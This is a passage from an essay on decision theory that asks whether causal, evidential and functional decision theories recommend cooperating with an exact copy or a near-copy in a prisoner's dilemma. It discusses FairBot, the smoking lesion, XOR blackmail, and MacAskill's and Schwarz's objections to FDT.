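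The inequality compares acts by the same conditional expectations that EDT uses, so the players' correlated choices can form an equilibrium in Spohn's sense without giving either player a causal reason to cooperate. This is why Spohn needs the reflexive model.

### Not knowing which player one is

Uncertainty about her own identity could also lead a causal decision theorist to cooperate. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent can't tell that she is in a simulation. Anyone facing the boxes might then be the simulated agent. If she is, taking only one box will cause the predictor to put the million in the real agent's box.

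Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and predicts accurately; otherwise, she predicts at random. Before the toss, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000.

When the agent faces the boxes, she must estimate the probability that she is the simulation. She chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, once in the simulation and once in reality. Halfing gives heads a probability of one half, which leaves a probability of one quarter that she is the simulation. Thirding gives each of the three possible choices a probability of one third.

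Suppose the real and simulated agents both care only about the real agent's money. With thirding, taking one box has an expected benefit of 1/3 × $1,000,000 and an expected cost of 2/3 × $1,000, so CDT recommends it. Halfing gives the same advice with these sums. If the transparent box instead holds $400,000, taking one box is still the better policy in advance, with an expected payoff of $750,000 compared with $650,000 for taking both. CDT with thirding still recommends one box, because a third of $1,000,000 is more than two thirds of $400,000, but CDT with halfing recommends both, because a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three quarters of $400,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether a general form of thirding can make CDT recommend the best advance policy in other problems like Newcomb's.

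In the token game, the player and her copy both certainly exist, so halfing and thirding agree. If neither knows which one she is, each can give herself an even chance of being the copy. Whether this makes a difference depends on who she wants to get the money.

A selfish player wants money for whichever player she is. Defecting gets her an extra 100 whether she is the original or the copy, so CDT still tells her to defect.

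Now suppose that both players want money only for the original. If the player is the original, cooperating costs the original 100. If she is the copy, cooperating gives the original 200, and she doesn't mind what it costs the copy. The expected benefit of cooperating is therefore

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 200 = +50

CDT now recommends cooperating, whatever she expects the other player to do. It would recommend this whenever her probability of being the copy was above one third.

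She cooperates because of both her goal and her uncertainty about which player she is. With even odds of being the original or the copy, she values a dollar for the other player as much as a dollar for herself, so she no longer faces the dilemma between selfish copies. Her goal would be easier to achieve if the players knew who was who, because the original would defect, the copy would cooperate, and the original would get 300.

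### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can sometimes cooperate by another method if each can read the other's code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, but near-copies may not. Adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect, even though comments don't affect how a program runs.

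Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, discusses a more tolerant program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit on their proof search is high enough. This is counterintuitive because each needs a proof about the other, so it seems that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

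The result depends on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove the statement "if p is provable, then p is true", then it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. A FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will, so their code implies that if p is provable, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, p is provable. Critch proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that programs with limited resources could find the proof and cooperate. The method also works between programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof. A program that defects against FairBot gains nothing, because FairBot finds no proof and defects too.

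Critch thinks this challenges CDT. He imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their choices at the same time. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so by causal standards each would do better to print "defect". Critch calls this reasoning misplaced, because it is logically impossible for a program to defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it.

This is close to Soares's objection that CDT relies on impossible outcomes, and a causal decision theorist can give the same reply. But a program's code causally affects an opponent who reads it, and an ordinary game against a copy has no such causal connection. A causal decision theorist choosing a program to enter against a FairBot in the token game should enter one that the FairBot can prove will cooperate. That program will get 200, while one that defects will get 100.

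If she is herself a program that follows CDT, and the FairBot has already read her code, she will defect. The FairBot will have found no proof that she would cooperate, so it defects too and she gets 100. To get 200, she would have had to rewrite her code before the FairBot read it.

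## Do the theories that cooperate with copies go wrong elsewhere?

EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, but each has unwelcome consequences in other problems. EDT can lead an agent to give up something she wants because doing so would be evidence of a good outcome, even though it does nothing to bring that outcome about. FDT avoids that mistake, but nobody has fully worked out how to apply it, and it sometimes recommends an act that the agent knows will leave her worse off.

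### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which Skyrms published in 1980. It is set in a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of them. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

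Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, refraining is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist refrains. The calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. But smoking has no effect on whether she gets cancer, so she gives up $1,000 merely for evidence that she is healthy.

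A far weaker correlation can have the same effect. Altair uses toxoplasmosis, an infection that cats carry and that may, on one speculation, make people fonder of cats. If s is the pleasure of adoring cats and B is the harm from the infection's symptoms, EDT recommends adoring cats only if

s/B > P(symptoms | adores cats) − P(symptoms | does not)

If the harm is 1,000 times the pleasure, an evidential decision theorist will avoid adoring cats once she thinks cat lovers are over 0.1 percentage points more likely to have symptoms. A causal decision theorist ignores the difference, because adoring cats doesn't infect anyone.

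Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem against EDT but also call the problem "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The problem therefore requires an agent who lives among people who decide differently from her and who doesn't know that they do. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Ahmed and Price have argued that such medical cases would have to be highly unusual.

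### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT also have an answer to the problem as it stands. The lesion affects what the agent does by giving her a desire to smoke. If she notices this desire, which philosophers call a "tickle", she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. Suppose the desire makes her certain that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 99% whatever she does, so smoking is worth $11,000, refraining is worth $10,000, and EDT recommends smoking. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this defence in the 1980s.

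The same reasoning can remove a player's reason to cooperate with a near-copy. Suppose the two share a temperament, and the near-copy acts on it 90% of the time. A player who knows her temperament is cooperative expects the near-copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so under EDT cooperating is worth 180 and defecting 280. If she knows her temperament is uncooperative, the values are 20 and 120. EDT recommends defecting in both cases, and recommends cooperating only if she doesn't know her temperament.

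Self-knowledge matters less if the near-copy runs the agent's decision procedure. If she notices that she is inclined to cooperate, the near-copy notices the same inclination and deliberates in the same way. Her final choice is still evidence about the near-copy's, because the inclination alone doesn't settle how the deliberation will end.

Eells also had a stronger version, in which an agent who keeps deliberating learns more and more about the beliefs and desires that will produce her act. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this version drives the probability of taking one box in Newcomb's problem to zero, so the agent takes both. If Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma is the same problem, she would also defect against a copy. An evidential decision theorist can't use the stronger version to justify smoking and still expect EDT to recommend cooperation.

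This could happen against a copy. Suppose a player is almost certain that her reasoning will end in defection, and thinks she would cooperate only if a cosmic ray struck her brain and reversed her choice. The ray wouldn't strike the copy too, so her cooperating would be evidence of a fault in her alone, and the copy would probably still defect. EDT would then recommend defecting.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader complaint against EDT with an example about cosmic rays. An agent can take either $1 or $100, and if a cosmic ray reverses her choice, she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray has reversed her choice, the expected value of taking it under EDT is −$900, so she chooses the $1. Her belief is then correct, because she ends up with the $100 only when a ray reverses that choice.

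### A letter about termites

The tickle defence doesn't help at all in a problem called XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true.) In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she would pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this.

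| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **No termites** | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| **Termites** | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

When the letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, but if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and she received the letter only because she was willing to pay.

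Knowing herself better wouldn't change her mind, because the link between paying and having no termites comes from the rule for sending the letter, not from a desire she could notice beforehand. Even if she is almost certain that she will pay, she still thinks that refusing would mean she has termites.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. A program that would pay loses $150 million if there is a scandal and $100 million otherwise, an average of $100.2 million. A program that would refuse loses $150 million only if there is a scandal, an average of $0.6 million.

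An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by comparing these averages before any letter arrives and then following the better policy. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this version of the theory "updateless", because the agent doesn't use her observations to revise the probabilities she uses to compare policies. It still recommends cooperating with a copy, and they think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. But its followers sometimes have to ignore what they can plainly see, and FDT's strangest advice comes from the same requirement.

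### How FDT chooses

FDT resembles CDT in that the agent intervenes on a graph and compares the results. The difference is what she changes. A causal decision theorist changes her own act, while a follower of FDT changes the output of the procedure that produces it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, she chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of what happens, and E is its expected value. P stands for her beliefs, x for what she has observed, and G for a graph of what depends on what, which must include logical dependence as well as causation. FDT(P, G, x) is a node in the graph for the output of her procedure on those inputs, and "do" stands for an intervention that sets that node to a.

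Against an exact copy in the token game, the calculation goes like this:

1. She draws arrows from the node for the procedure's output to her own act and to the copy's.
2. She sets the output to "cooperate". Both players then cooperate, and she gets 200.
3. She sets the output to "defect". Both players then defect, and she gets 100.
4. She cooperates.

In the smoking lesion problem, a follower of FDT smokes because her procedure's output doesn't affect her chance of cancer. She also refuses to pay when the letter about termites comes, because whether the house has termites doesn't depend on her procedure either. A causal decision theorist refuses too, but they disagree about what would have happened if she had paid. He says that the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000. She says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and, since the house has termites,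 would not have sent the letter.

FDT therefore agrees with EDT about copies and with CDT about lesions. This is principled only if the agent has a reason to draw an arrow in the graph to the copy and no arrow to the lesion.

### Supposing what logic rules out

If her procedure in fact outputs "cooperate", then in step 3 she has to reason from a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

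Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) regard the difficulty of reasoning about logically impossible suppositions as technical. Mathematicians already reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation probably contains a contradiction. A follower of FDT also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor would respond if her decision procedure had a different output.

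The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, but a follower of FDT can usually see in advance that she will cooperate with her copy, so supposing that she defects is more like supposing that 7 is even.

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he finds such suppositions troubling. If the agent accepts whatever follows from a contradiction, she can conclude anything at all about her copy. If she instead stays certain of elementary arithmetic, her degrees of belief break the rules of probability, because some of that arithmetic implies that the procedure doesn't output "defect", which contradicts what she is supposing.

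Schwarz also asks whether, if her procedure had a different output in the token game, it would also have a different output in other games. If so, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt to make the reasoning precise, in which a program searches for proofs of statements such as "if the procedure outputs a, the payoff is 3" and picks the option with the best payoff it can prove. They show how this can fail with a trivial procedure that always outputs "low", where the payoffs for high, medium and low are 3, 2 and 1. The program can prove that the procedure never outputs "medium". In ordinary logic a false condition implies anything, so the program can also prove that if the procedure outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. It may therefore pick "medium" as the best option.

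This particular failure doesn't arise when the program evaluates its own choice. If the program could prove that it would never pick some option, it could also prove that picking that option led to the best payoff. It would then pick the option, contradicting the first proof. Soares and Fallenstein still think the example casts doubt on whether logical implication is the right way to understand "what would happen if".

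Schwarz suggests that the agent avoid supposing anything impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who cooperates in this game, which is possible even if she isn't. But she would still have to decide whether her copy would then be a different kind of person too, so this doesn't settle where to draw the arrows.

Part of the problem, MacDermott and colleagues point out, is that nobody can yet say how an agent using functional decision theory could discover, "even in principle", what depends logically on her procedure. An evidential decision theorist can learn what she needs by watching similar agents, and a causal decision theorist can learn what she needs from an experiment that assigns acts at random.

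### Two reasons for a 90% match

The right graph is easy to guess for an exact copy, because two runs of one program obviously share a procedure, but much harder to guess for a near-copy. A match probability of 0.9 is high enough for EDT to recommend cooperating in the token game, but FDT's advice depends on why the players match.

Suppose the near-copy runs the player's procedure with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin, as in Soares's division into two cases. Under FDT, the expected value of cooperating is then 180 and that of defecting is 120, so the player cooperates.

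Now suppose the players use different procedures, but a childhood trait inclines both towards the same choice, and they again match 90% of the time. The near-copy's choice doesn't depend on the output of the FDT agent's procedure, so the agent uses the fixed probability p, as a CDT agent would, and defects.

| Reason for the match | EDT: cooperate, defect | FDT: cooperate, defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared procedure or coin toss** | 180, 120 | 180, 120 |
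| **Shared trait, different procedures** | 180, 120 | 200p, 200p + 100 |

EDT's simple calculation is the same in both rows, provided that she hasn't already noticed the trait in herself.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He argues that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although that recommendation is supposed to be one of its attractions. For example, a predictor might base its prediction on the agent's nationality, if people from one country usually took one box and people from another usually took both. The prediction could be very reliable without depending on the agent's decision procedure.

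Defenders of FDT accept the result and say that taking both boxes is correct in such a case. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* states the assumption needed for one-boxing, which is that the predictor and the agent both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This position is consistent, and the same reasoning lets a follower of FDT smoke. But it means FDT doesn't support cooperating with everyone who is very likely to make the same choice. A player who cooperates with her twin because they nearly always agree may be following EDT without realising it.

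### How could she tell which near-copy she faces?

The record of past games wouldn't help the player, because the two players' choices match 90% of the time in both kinds of pair. A randomised experiment wouldn't help either, because neither player causally influences the other. If researchers made one player in each pair cooperate, the other's choice would stay the same in both kinds of pair.

She could learn more by seeing how the near-copy behaves when the problem changes. Suppose researchers give both players a series of unfamiliar games in which her procedure sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another. A near-copy that shares her procedure should usually change its answer when she does, while one that shares only a cooperative trait might keep cooperating throughout. If she can read the near-copy's code, she may be able to check directly whether it shares her procedure.

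Even this wouldn't settle every case. A trait might work by making certain arguments seem convincing, and so be part of how she reasons. It is then unclear whether the players share a procedure or have different procedures influenced by the same trait. Altair, describing an earlier theory of the same kind, admits that there is no systematic way to decide which events in a graph count as results of the same calculation.

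Soares and Fallenstein raise the difficulty with an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate if the opponent's choice really depends on her procedure. This dependence seems clear when the opponent is a program whose instructions refer to hers. They have no general answer for programs that merely correlate with hers, or for people who act on a rough idea of what she will do.

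If the player is unsure, she can still apply FDT by assigning probabilities. In the token game, cooperating is 100 better if the near-copy runs her procedure and 100 worse if it doesn't, whether it follows a trait or a coin. She should therefore cooperate if the probability that it runs her procedure is above one half. In the first row of the table, that probability is 0.8. If she can't tell which row describes her near-copy, she needs to be more than 62.5% confident that the first one does in order to cooperate.

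MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. For example, a long series of near-copies could each match the player's choice 90% of the time. The first is the one that shares her procedure, each later one differs slightly from the one before, and the last shares only her temperament. Somewhere in the series, FDT would switch from cooperating to defecting.

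A switch in a theory's advice isn't a fault in itself. EDT's advice also switches at q = 0.75, but cooperating and defecting have equal EDT values there, so the wrong choice loses little near that point. FDT's advice could change just as smoothly if sharing a procedure came in degrees. If sharing is all or nothing, cooperating goes from 60 ahead of defecting to 100 behind in a single step, although the near-copies on either side of that step are almost identical.

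### Which function does a machine compute?

MacAskill's deeper doubt is whether there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose an electronic circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage means "true", the circuit computes "and", but if high voltage means "false", it computes "or". The circuit's physical properties don't determine which reading is correct.

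FDT's advice depends on whether two systems compute the same function. If that depends on how someone interprets the systems, then so does the advice. The payoffs in the token game rule out some interpretations because they determine which physical act counts as cooperating, but they don't determine how finely to describe the process that leads to the act. Two players may both be "weighing up the payoffs" on a coarse description and be running quite different calculations on a more detailed one.

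Calculators make convincing examples of logical dependence because everyone agrees about what their symbols mean, but there is no such agreement about what a brain calculates when a person decides whether to trust someone.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a philosophy journal article defending FDT, Benjamin Levinstein and Soares acknowledge part of this difficulty. They think that FDT can handle the standard problems without a complete theory, but that a full statement of it will need an account of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. The account of similarity would matter for a near-copy, since the standard problems usually stipulate that the players reason alike.

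### Schwarz and the decision to have a child

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable, and his father may have followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that his father would have had none and he would never have existed. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. For example, suppose a miserable life with children is worth 10 to him, a childless life 30, and not existing 0. Let r be the probability that his father followed FDT, and assume his father would have had a child anyway if he hadn't. Under FDT, having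 children then has a value of 10 and not having them has a value of 30 × (1 − r), so FDT recommends having them whenever r is above two thirds.

A causal decision theorist points out that the man already exists and nothing he does now will change that, so he should choose a life worth 30 over one worth 10. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

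One commenter replied that the story is inconsistent, because if every ancestor had children only for fear of not existing, the explanation never reaches a first ancestor with a reason to begin. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's theory to be a matter of probability, so nothing in the story is impossible. He added that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here.

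FDT may do better in one odd sense. A policy of having no children would mean that some of the people who would have followed it never exist. If those missing lives count as zeros in the average, FDT can do better, as it does in the sum above, but if the average includes only people who exist and have to choose, those who have no children do better. As in the dispute about riches, the result depends on whom one compares.

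### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's main example of what he calls FDT's bizarre recommendations involves a starker choice. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated her choice and put a bomb in the left box only if it predicted she would take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying it expected the agent to take the right box.

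CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking the left-hand box. If the agent's procedure outputs "left" when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb there, so she saves $100. This policy carries a one in 10²⁴ risk of death, so FDT recommends it unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, so she knows what will happen if she takes either box, and FDT still recommends the one that is certainly worse. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* begins its point-by-point reply by contesting this objection.

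Defenders of FDT usually answer that the example describes the one case in a trillion trillion where a good policy turns out badly. Nearly all agents who would take the left-hand box on seeing a bomb never see one, and they keep their $100. On this view, the agent is like a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. But the agent, unlike a gambler who has already lost, can still take the right-hand box and live.

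Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a similar result in a version of the blackmail problem where the demand is $1,000 and the threatened harm is $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs an average of $900, which is less than $1,000. FDT recommends refusing even when the agent is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane even if the blackmailer wanted only $1, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

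Such problems need to be set up carefully, because an agent could decide to take whichever box the note says she won't take, and then no note could be accurate. MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They solve it by having the predictor predict how the agent would respond to one particular observation. In MacAskill's case, this could be seeing a bomb on the left together with the note. The case is then consistent, and the objection to FDT remains.

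### Cooperating without taking the bomb

Neither the bomb nor the decision about children closely resembles the game with a copy. In both, the agent already knows the result of the other party's decision, whereas a player in the token game doesn't know what her copy has chosen. The agent facing the bomb can see it, and the man knows that his father had a child.

MacDermott and colleagues' account lets us separate these features. They describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a policy without updating on what she has observed, and she uses a graph that includes logical dependence. They also consider theories that make only one of these changes. The table shows what several theories recommend against an exact copy, and in Newcomb's problem when the agent can see that both boxes are full.

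| Theory | Both boxes visibly full | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Defect |
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Cooperate |
| FDT that uses observations | Take both | Cooperate |
| Standard FDT | Take one | Cooperate |

Someone who leaves visible money behind does so because of how a predictor would have responded to a different policy. A follower of FDT takes the bomb for the same reason. The table shows that this kind of reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperating with a copy. A follower of updateless CDT ignores what they have seen but still defects. A follower of the version of FDT that uses observations cooperates, and would presumably also take the right-hand box and advise the man to have no children.

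Someone who wants to cooperate with copies can therefore reject FDT's advice about the bomb. She would then also pay a blackmailer once the threat had arrived, which gives up some of FDT's appeal. She would still need an account of logical dependence, because the version of FDT that uses observations relies on the same kind of graph. MacAskill's bomb case is a strong objection to standard FDT but a weak one to cooperating with a copy. His doubt about which function a system computes applies directly to the near-copy.

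*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate about such cases as an impasse between people with deeply held intuitions. It suggests that FDT's supporters and academic philosophers have different aims, and proposes reading FDT in terms of commitment. This would make the advice about the bomb less strange, because before the prediction a causal decision theorist would also commit to taking the left-hand box. The commitment would almost certainly save her $100.

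But if FDT only describes the commitments an agent would have wanted to make, it doesn't contradict CDT about what to do without one. A player who made no commitment before the copying would then have no reason from FDT to cooperate.
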